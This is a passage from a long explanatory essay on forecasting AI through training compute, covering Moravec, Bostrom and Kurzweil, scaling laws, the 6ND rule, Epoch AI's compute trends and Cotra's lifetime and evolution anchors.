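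Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials were needed, how much each cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. A production function, which economists use to calculate output from the quantities of inputs, would be better still. It would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. One could then use it with the expected improvement in hardware to work out the best research plan and how long it would take. Without such a function, the model had odd consequences. If extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

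Their exchange ends without the formula. Hanson was asking about engineers' experiments, but his request also fits the training of a neural network, where each example is a trial that takes some number of operations to process. Multiplying the number of examples by the operations per example gives the training compute. Deep learning made this calculation easier because it moved much of the trial and error from people, whose output is hard to predict, to machines that do a known amount of arithmetic.

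### Teaching a machine like a child

Bostrom came closer than Moravec to recognizing the problem with training compute, because he considered how it grows. He wanted machines to learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects through cameras, microphones and robot limbs. Neural networks were usually trained by backpropagation, as they are now. Bostrom wrote that this was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to rise "dramatically" with the number of neurons. Backpropagation also required the error for every output neuron, which the real world rarely supplies.

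He hoped for a better learning rule than backpropagation, and did not ask how much computation backpropagation would need to train a network the size of a brain. One candidate was Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. It needs no teaching signal and might work better in large networks, although he thought it would have to be combined with learning from rewards and perhaps with undiscovered methods. He believed that the brain probably used very few rules, maybe two or three, and that scientists were not far from identifying them. He therefore treated the large amount of computation needed for training as a reason to wait for neuroscience, and it did not change his estimate of the hardware needed.

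Bostrom also asked how much of the brain's ability comes from evolution. If each mental function depended on complicated inborn wiring, engineers would have a much harder job. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is adaptable. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, cells there became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If experience organises most of the cortex, a machine needs the right learning rules and a rough initial structure, followed by something like a childhood. That childhood would take years for a machine running at brain speed, and Bostrom's dates don't include this delay. But the delay is short compared with the 20 years between his earliest and latest dates for the hardware.

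Bostrom saw that only one machine would have to go through the learning process. Later machines could load the first one's connection strengths and immediately perform as well. He used this to argue that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. In his paper, copying therefore affects what happens after the first human-level machine exists, but not the resources needed to produce it.

### Kurzweil's educated machines

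In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that his work on speech recognition had involved spending years teaching one research computer to follow continuous speech, with thousands of hours of recordings and constant correction. Other computers could then download the trained patterns in seconds. He wrote that hardware with the brain's capacity is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and that the organisation and content of the software also matter.

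Kurzweil also predicted that by the 2010s computers would be able to read and understand documents, and that people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Developers train language models in a similar way, but a language model acquires whatever understanding it has by processing enormous amounts of text, whereas Kurzweil expected machines to understand text before they read everything.

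He found scanning the brain and copying its design more compelling than having a machine learn by reading, since copying would save engineers from repeating billions of years of evolution. He estimated that the genome encodes this design in only about 100 million bytes once redundancy is removed, and wrote that contact with the world then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex. By this account, nearly everything in an adult brain comes from learning, so a machine built from a copied design would still have most of its learning to do.

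The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who had bet against Kurzweil on when a machine would pass for human in conversation, objected that most human experience is not book learning. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil agreed, and answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people and by watching human interaction over the web. In a 2013 article for The Futurist, he wrote that an artificial neocortex would need "many iterations of education" to learn a new skill, as a biological one does, but could then share the skill with all the other artificial ones.

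Kurzweil did not say how many iterations were needed or how many operations each would take. He based his dates on the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it around 2023. His calculation would be the same if educating the machine took a thousand times longer.

### No total to extrapolate

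The early forecasters did consider learning, but it is fair to criticize them for not tracking how much computation people had used to train programs. Moravec plotted the power per dollar of 150 computers and Kurzweil plotted it for 49. Neither made a similar graph for training, so they had no trend in training computation from which to forecast a date.

The mathematics was no obstacle. Kurzweil's model of progress in computing already contained a running total of operations:

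W = C × ∫ N·V dt

V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, N is the amount of money spent on computing, and C is a constant. N times V is the speed of all the computers in use, and the integral adds up everything they have ever computed. Kurzweil assumed that this total determines W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, so hardware in his model improves at an increasing rate. He could have applied the same sum to a single machine's learning.

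Forecasters probably felt less need to calculate training compute because a trained network can be copied. If a company pays for training once and sells a million robots, the training cost per robot is small, and the price of each robot's computer looks like the constraint. But the company has to pay for all the training before it can sell the first robot. To predict when that could happen, a forecaster would have needed to know how training compute grows as a network approaches the size of a brain. In 1998 Bostrom could say only that training time rose "dramatically", which is too vague to extrapolate.

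## Training compute and how it depends on the size of a model

The first widely read graph of training compute came out in May 2018 in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post that most people call "AI and Compute". In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how many operations it had taken to train some of the best-known AI systems since 2012. They plotted the total for each model, rather than the speed of a single chip (which is close to what Moravec and Kurzweil had done) or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought this total was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

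They estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they used the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first method gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second gives 5.0 × 10^17.

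AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for less than a week. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took 300,000 times as much computation, which meant that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have raised it only sevenfold. Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing that fast. Growth then slowed. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, when the trend implied more than 500 times as much.

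Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, looked for a steadier trend in 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, a few companies also trained much larger models, whose training compute doubled about every ten months. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted a single trend to 15 systems, without separating the very large models from the rest. That separation is debatable because Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the large models by intuition.

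The data from before 2010 cover only 19 systems, but they help explain why early forecasters paid so little attention to training compute. It was growing at about the pace of Moore's law, so anyone who extrapolated the speed of computers was unknowingly extrapolating training compute too. The totals were also tiny. By 2010 the trend had reached about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which the brain would perform in two seconds at the speed Moravec estimated. By 2022 the trend for the largest models had reached 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

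### Why more training kept paying off

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps. The calculation behind each step uses only a small batch of examples from the data and is reliable only near the parameters' current values, so a large network needs a great many steps.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, normally trained their models for 250,000 steps, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step. A model trained this way processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six times the number in their dataset, with a forward and a backward pass for each token.

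A developer would have little reason to pay for more steps if the benefit soon ran out. Kaplan and colleagues found that it did not. They scored each model by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

C is the training compute, assuming that developers use it to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes a million times as much. These returns look poor, but they were predictable over many powers of ten of compute. A developer with more money knew roughly how much lower the loss would be, which the Netflix Prize teams of 2007 could not have known. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve has to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their largest models.

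### Two operations to run, six to train

A layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers coming into it by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters takes

about 2N FLOP per token.

The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically accounted for less than 10% of the total. Ignoring it is less safe for models that read very long documents. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the extra work in a 70-billion-parameter model of standard shape equals 2N once the text reaches about 100,000 tokens.

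Training adds the backward pass, in which the computer makes two calculations for each parameter. It works out how the error depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust it, and how the error depends on the layer's input, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. That makes 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, or 6N per token. For D training tokens,

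training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, because the exact number of parameters is slightly lower. OpenAI also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. By that estimate, a brain would need ten years to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training took.

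Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so training a model takes as much computation as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio of training compute to runtime compute per token depends only on the amount of training data.

### How much text a larger model needs

To predict how much compute a larger model will take to train, a forecaster also has to know how many more tokens its developers will use. For about two years after GPT-3, most developers hardly changed the number of tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

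Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training over 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine different levels, trained models of several sizes at each level, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They also fitted a formula to their results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. With 6ND fixed, a larger N reduces the second term but increases the third, because the model can then train on fewer tokens. The best model balances the two. As compute increased, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate in all three of the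 paper's analyses.

They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Developers normally reduce it during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so a model they measured partway through did worse than it would have in a shorter run with a schedule set for that length. Most of their models were also very small. Another difference, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is that Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary and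 word positions, while Hoffmann's team did.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the cost of a model with ten times as many parameters.

| Rule for choosing the data | Increase in tokens | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same data for every model | None | 10 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2.3 times | 23 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times | 100 times |

With Chinchilla's ratio, D equals 20N, so

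training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

Since running a model with N parameters takes 2N FLOP per token, training compute grows as the square of the compute needed to run the model. Hoffmann and colleagues project 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute for a model with a billion parameters and 1.23 × 10^22 for one with 10 billion, which closely matches this relationship. The exponent is approximate, because one of their analyses favours slightly more data and smaller models as compute increases. They could also check the extrapolation against only two large models, Chinchilla and Gopher.

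Because training compute grows with the square of runtime compute, a forecaster who puts the brain's speed ten times too low, and assumes a network with that runtime compute, will put the training compute a hundred times too low. At the 1990s rate of hardware growth, that shifts the forecast date by about seven to ten years, whereas a tenfold error would shift it by three to five. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed covers four powers of ten, so the training compute of the corresponding networks covers eight.

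AI developers kept using the brain as a yardstick after they began to count training compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, is widely quoted as saying in 2019 that the company would run a brain-sized model within five years. The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from that July, includes his remarks about a brain-sized network but gives no date for building one. Brockman called it an old hypothesis that a network close to the size of the brain "can be trained to be an AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and said OpenAI was about "five orders of magnitude" away from building one. At OpenAI's own trend of the time, one doubling every 3.4 months, a hundred-thousandfold increase takes a little under five years, which is consistent with the five-year forecast.

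Brockman was probably comparing parameters with synapses. OpenAI's largest language model then had 1.5 billion parameters, and 100,000 times that is 150 trillion, close to Moravec's figure of 100 trillion synapses. The newspaper took him to mean a computer 100,000 times more powerful. That is right for running the larger network at the same number of tokens per second, but training it would take 10 billion times as much computation under the square relation. Hoffmann and colleagues published their result almost three years later, so neither Brockman nor the newspaper could have used it.

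### How developers loosened the link

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a developer also has to pay for running the model. If customers use it to process U tokens over its lifetime, the total cost is

6ND + 2NU = 2N × (3D + U).

When U is much larger than 3D, nearly all the computation goes into running the model. The developer then does better by training a smaller model on more data to make up for its size.

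Some developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla used. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times Chinchilla's ratio. Training it took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3, but running it takes only about a hundredth of GPT-3's computation per token. A forecaster who knew only the training totals would have expected the two models to need about the same computation to run.

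Mixture-of-experts models take less compute to run than their total size suggests. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In both rules, N then stands for the number of active parameters, meaning those that a token passes through. Trinity Large, another model in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every token had used every parameter, the total would have been about 30 times as high. The computer still has to store all 400 billion parameters in memory.

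In reinforcement learning, running the model is part of training it. A model with N parameters produces an attempt at a problem, using about 2N FLOP per token, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training on it takes another 6N per token, for a total of about 8N. The number of attempts has no fixed relation to the size of the model. Epoch AI notes that most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing the games that supplied its data.

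Developers must choose how to divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this choice with small chess models, which were pretrained to predict the moves in human games and then trained with reinforcement learning to solve puzzles. When compute was limited, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As compute increased, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If the same holds for large language models, a growing share of their training compute will depend on the amount of reinforcement learning rather than on model size.

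The square relation still gives a rough upper limit on size. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 2 trillion active parameters. It would be smaller if xAI trained it on more data per parameter or used a large share of the compute for reinforcement learning. A developer could build a larger model, but according to Chinchilla's ratio, it would perform worse for the same training compute and cost more to run.

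### The largest training runs

Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of training data, so outsiders have to estimate the training compute. Epoch AI calculates it from the number of parameters and training tokens if it knows them, and otherwise from the number of chips and the training time. When it has neither, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose training compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

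| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips, training time and company statements |

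Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the fivefold figure, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the baseline for forecasts. Starting from GPT-3, that rate predicts between 4 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and Grok 4's total was within that range. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27, is only about twice Grok 4's total, although the model came out in 2026. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or some developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing the total.

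Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these two trends would multiply compute by 5.2 each year, close to the growth Epoch AI observes. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and cheaper computing for one quarter. Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecast dates on the price of computing, which accounts for only the smaller share. Moravec was willing to wait for better hardware and did not expect spending to grow exponentially too.

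The growth also has three physical sources. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown by 69% a year, the length of the run by 53% and the speed of each chip by 41%. By the same logarithmic measure, about 40% of the growth comes from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips. This is another way of dividing up the same growth, because more chips and longer runs both cost more.

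Final training runs are only part of developers' spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of running models for customers. Even within research and development, final runs account for less than half of compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

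Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. The length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster than they do now.

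## The lifetime anchor: a brain's computation from birth to adulthood

A forecaster who has an estimate of the brain's operations per second needs only one more number to turn it into a training total: the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second gives a total of 10^23 operations. He could have calculated this in the 1990s. The factory computer he described in 1998, a thousand times as fast as a robot's brain, could perform about 31 such lifetimes of computation in a year.

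The lifetime total depends far more on the brain's speed than on the length of childhood. Stopping at 18 lowers the total by less than half, and Cotra notes that starting the count at conception would not change it materially. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives lifetime totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A tenfold error in the speed changes the lifetime total tenfold, but it changes the training compute of a brain-sized network a hundredfold if the network is trained at Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters.

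### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra did not expect engineers to match a child's efficiency, so she adjusted the anchor upward. Models in 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. She estimated that GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

Cotra also compared human designs with nature's, using a brief investigation by Christiano. Human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought a brain's operations per second were more like energy use, and a lifetime's operations more like manufacturing cost. Since she had already allowed for a model that runs on ten times the brain's FLOP/s, the training total needed a correction of more than tenfold. Training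 compute also grows roughly with the square of runtime compute, which supported the same conclusion.

None of this yields a particular number, so Cotra chose a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", which puts the median at about 10^27 FLOP. She thought that if the lifetime is the right anchor, there was an even chance that 1,000 lifetimes of computation would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She gave the factor a spread of about five powers of ten, with a longer tail on the high side.

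Cotra then set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she assumed that a company would already have trained a transformative model if so little computation were enough. These changes removed about 30% of the distribution and raised the median of what remained, which may be why Epoch AI's summary of her report gives both 10^27 and 10^28.

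Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. It implied a large chance that someone could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, but many companies with that much money had not done so. It also required far less computation than she estimated by extrapolating from existing networks to one the size of a brain. She thought the anchor could still be right if a transformative model needed only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, with feedback every few seconds, or if researchers found a way to train a brain-sized network on far less data than the trends implied, but she considered both unlikely.

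### Models measured in brain-years

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 3.15 × 10^22 operations in a year. Dividing a model's training compute by this number gives that compute in brain-years.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Brain-years | 32-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 670 | 21 |
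| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 FLOP | About 30,000 | Nearly 1,000 |

Google's language model PaLM was well past the raw anchor in 2022. With Moravec's figure for the brain, training runs first passed the anchor in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used more than 10^23 FLOP to learn Go. With the highest brain speed that Carlsmith finds plausible, they first passed it with Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs have therefore passed the raw anchor for every brain speed in Carlsmith's plausible range.

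They have also roughly reached Cotra's adjusted figure. The New York Times total for GPT-6 Astra, relayed by Parekh, is just short of 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic may have come close a few months earlier with Claude Mythos. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first guessed 10^27 FLOP for that model, then lowered this to about 5 × 10^26, assuming three months of training on a third of a data centre with 500,000 chips. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the same model, notes that 10^27 roughly fits the longer trend in training compute. If Cotra's median is really 10^28, fivefold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra would reach it in early 2028.

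In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month, equivalent to more than 400 lifetimes of brain computation. Lee expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to perform 10^27 operations in less than a week.

### Does a lifetime have to be lived in order?

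A child's operations happen one after another in a single brain, while a data centre spreads its operations over many chips. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If that run lasted a hundred days, each GPU did about as much arithmetic as one brain.

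This works because a network can learn from many examples at once. It is less clear whether a more brainlike program could do so. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the question in discussing his post *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021). If ten copies of an artificial eight-year-old spent an hour on different activities, such as reading about trucks or watching a programme about baking, could a developer merge what they learned into one mind? A commenter saw no reason why not. Animals cannot split and merge, so the fact that they don't is no evidence that their learning algorithms would prevent it. Byrnes agreed that learning in parallel should help, but thought some lessons have to come in order, as a student must learn multiplication before advanced algebra.

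If much of the learning has to happen in order, the total number of operations alone does not determine how long training takes. The developer also needs hardware that can run a single copy much faster than a brain. Byrnes calculated that at the pace of AlphaStar's training, a childhood's worth of learning, at 10^24 FLOP, would take 140 days, with the model processing about 80 seconds of experience every second. This assumes that the brainlike program is as easy to divide among chips as AlphaStar was.

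### The same computation, much more data

The lifetime anchor assumes that engineers' methods turn computation into ability about as efficiently as a brain does, or less efficiently by some known factor. The main evidence against this assumption is how much data models need. Training compute is the amount of experience multiplied by the computation per second of experience, and brains and models use very different proportions of the two.

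| Learner | Experience, in lifetimes | Computation, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaStar | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12,000 | 0.4 |

The experience figures in the first three rows are Cotra's. The figure for Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model trained on 36 trillion tokens, uses her reading speed of about three tokens a second. All of them understate the gap, because they assume a person who reads or plays nonstop for 32 years. GPT-3 was trained on a hundred times as much material as such a person could take in, but used only about a three-hundredth as much computation per second of material.

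Current methods let developers get only a little closer to the human combination by training a bigger network on less text. One lifetime of reading is about 3 billion tokens, a hundredth of what GPT-3 was trained on. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, a larger network could not fully make up for so little text, even with unlimited computation.

This is a strong objection to treating 10^24 FLOP as enough for a language model. It is a weaker objection to the anchor in general, because developers can often make up for a model's slower learning by giving it more data, such as thousands of lifetimes of text. But nobody can collect thousands of lifetimes of experience in, for example, running a particular company, and a model that learns slowly will do worse at such tasks however much computation its developer uses.

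### What a newborn already has

The lifetime calculation starts at birth, so it leaves out whatever went into forming the newborn's brain. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with expectations about what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects behave. If so, a network that starts from random parameters would need extra computation to learn them. She thought the extra computation might be modest, either because researchers could build in the same expectations after some trial and error, or because the model would need only a fixed amount of additional learning at the start.

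Kurzweil and Moravec pointed out that the genome is too small to hold most of the information in an adult brain. Cotra puts the genome at 750 megabytes. If each synapse holds one byte, as Moravec assumed, the brain's synapses hold over 130,000 times as much.

But a short set of instructions can still be extremely valuable. The mouse genome is about the same size as the human one, so genome size is a poor guide to how capable the resulting brain will be. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the parameters it produces, yet researchers spent decades working out what to put in it. Training compute leaves out that effort, just as the lifetime anchor leaves out whatever it took to produce the genome. Comparing a lifetime with a training run is therefore fair only if the researchers' program is about as good a starting point as the newborn's brain.

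The genome may also supply goals for learning. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, presents the hypothesis that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. A cost function is the score that a learner tries to improve, like the loss in a language model. The essay also describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which acquires its content during the animal's life. If this is right, people learn most of what they know during their lifetimes, as the anchor assumes, but they may need so little data partly because inherited goals direct their attention to the right things.

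### Copying the brain's way of learning

Byrnes defends the lifetime anchor on the assumption that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep learning, that people could understand it, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He doesn't fully believe this and argues only for what would follow if it were true. A program using such an algorithm should need about as much data as a person does, so the amount of text GPT-3 needed wouldn't be a good guide. The low cost wouldn't count against the anchor either, because companies couldn't have used an algorithm that nobody had found.

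He also thinks that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts human inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate already includes much of that inefficiency because it translates the brain's activity into operations on a computer. Byrnes calculates that 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 200 kilowatts on existing hardware, compared with 20 watts for a brain. It would be odd to multiply this ten-thousandfold penalty by another thousand because human devices are generally worse than natural ones. This is a good reply to the comparison with manufacturing, but it doesn't address the evidence from data. Converting neurons to FLOP accounts only for the hardware, while GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of reading reflect how its algorithm learns.

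Byrnes goes further and expects the right factor to be well below one. A circuit of 30 neurons might exist only to send a wave of activity around a loop, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Such savings are plausible, but Moravec's 10^14 already includes them, since he estimated what efficient programs would need to do the same job as the tissue. Applying Byrnes's discount to that figure would count the savings twice and make the estimate too low.

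On Byrnes's assumptions, training could cost less than $10 million once the algorithm is known. One commenter objected that this conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions, especially the one that people would discover this algorithm before some other method succeeded. Byrnes agreed that his argument gives no reason to believe them. A forecaster who uses this version of the anchor has to predict a scientific discovery, and the growth of computing power is little help in predicting one.

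### After the crossing

PaLM's training in 2022 used two and a half lifetimes of computation, but the model had nothing like the effect of an industrial revolution, which Cotra took to mean raising the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. In April 2026, after several more years of larger models, Greenblatt estimated that AI accounted for about 0.5% of US GDP. A lifetime of computation was therefore not enough with the methods of the early 2020s, and Cotra was right to move the anchor up. It might still be enough with a different learning algorithm, because no developer has tried it with one that learns from as little data as a child. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of Byrnes's revised series, reports that he does not regard today's language models as AGI and still treats brainlike AI as a separate problem.

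It is too early to judge the adjusted figure, because GPT-6 Astra is new and companies take time to reorganise around a technology. Cotra's 10^27 was also a median, so even if the anchor is right, she gave a 50% chance that 2020 methods would need more computation. Developers in 2026 get more out of each operation, so GPT-6 Astra is a more favourable test than the one she described.

Her argument from companies' inaction now looks weaker than it did in 2020. At the 2019 price that Byrnes takes from her report, about $10 million for 10^24 FLOP, GPT-4's training compute would have cost around $200 million. A large technology company could have paid that, but none had spent so much on a model. Yet by Greenblatt's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $55 billion a year by April 2026, mostly from models at least that large. Companies needed time to learn how to build such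 models, but they had also left a very profitable investment untried. Their inaction in 2020 was therefore only weak evidence that the computation they could already afford would not be enough.

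## The evolution anchor: the computation performed by our ancestors

The lifetime total leaves out the computation that went into evolving a newborn's brain. The evolution anchor is an estimate of that computation. Cotra puts it at about 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the lifetime total.

### Early versions of the argument

People were making this argument before deep learning. Yudkowsky's dialogue has a scene set in "2006 or thereabouts", in which somebody on the internet adds up the computation of every brain that existed before modern humans and gets about 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky says he remembers only that the figure was 10^40-something. The poster concludes that AI is a long way off, and claims to have corrected Moravec's mistake of counting the operations that run a brain but not those that created it.

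In a 2008 comment that he reposted in *Eric Baum* (2009), the physicist Steve Hsu also complained that most analyses address what it takes to simulate a brain but "do not ask what is required to evolve one". He thought this requirement made AI look remote even if Moore's law continued for a long time, and that copying the brain was the best hope.

Hsu was drawing on *What Is Thought?*, a 2004 book by the AI researcher Eric Baum. Baum estimated the number of creatures rather than the number of operations. Palermo (2020) gives Baum's estimate as around 10^35, while *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives a range of 10^30 to 10^40. Even the low end is a trillion times Moravec's 10^18 survival experiments.

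To get a number of operations, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They allowed for 10^19 insects, gave each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons × 10 = 10^25 neurons.

They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The answer depends on the neuron model. Models that lump neurons together need as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and very detailed ones need about 10^10. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but their own inputs produce 10^34 at the low end. Over a year, the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

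The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would bring the speed to about 10^31 FLOP/s. They concluded that simulating evolution in this way was far out of reach.

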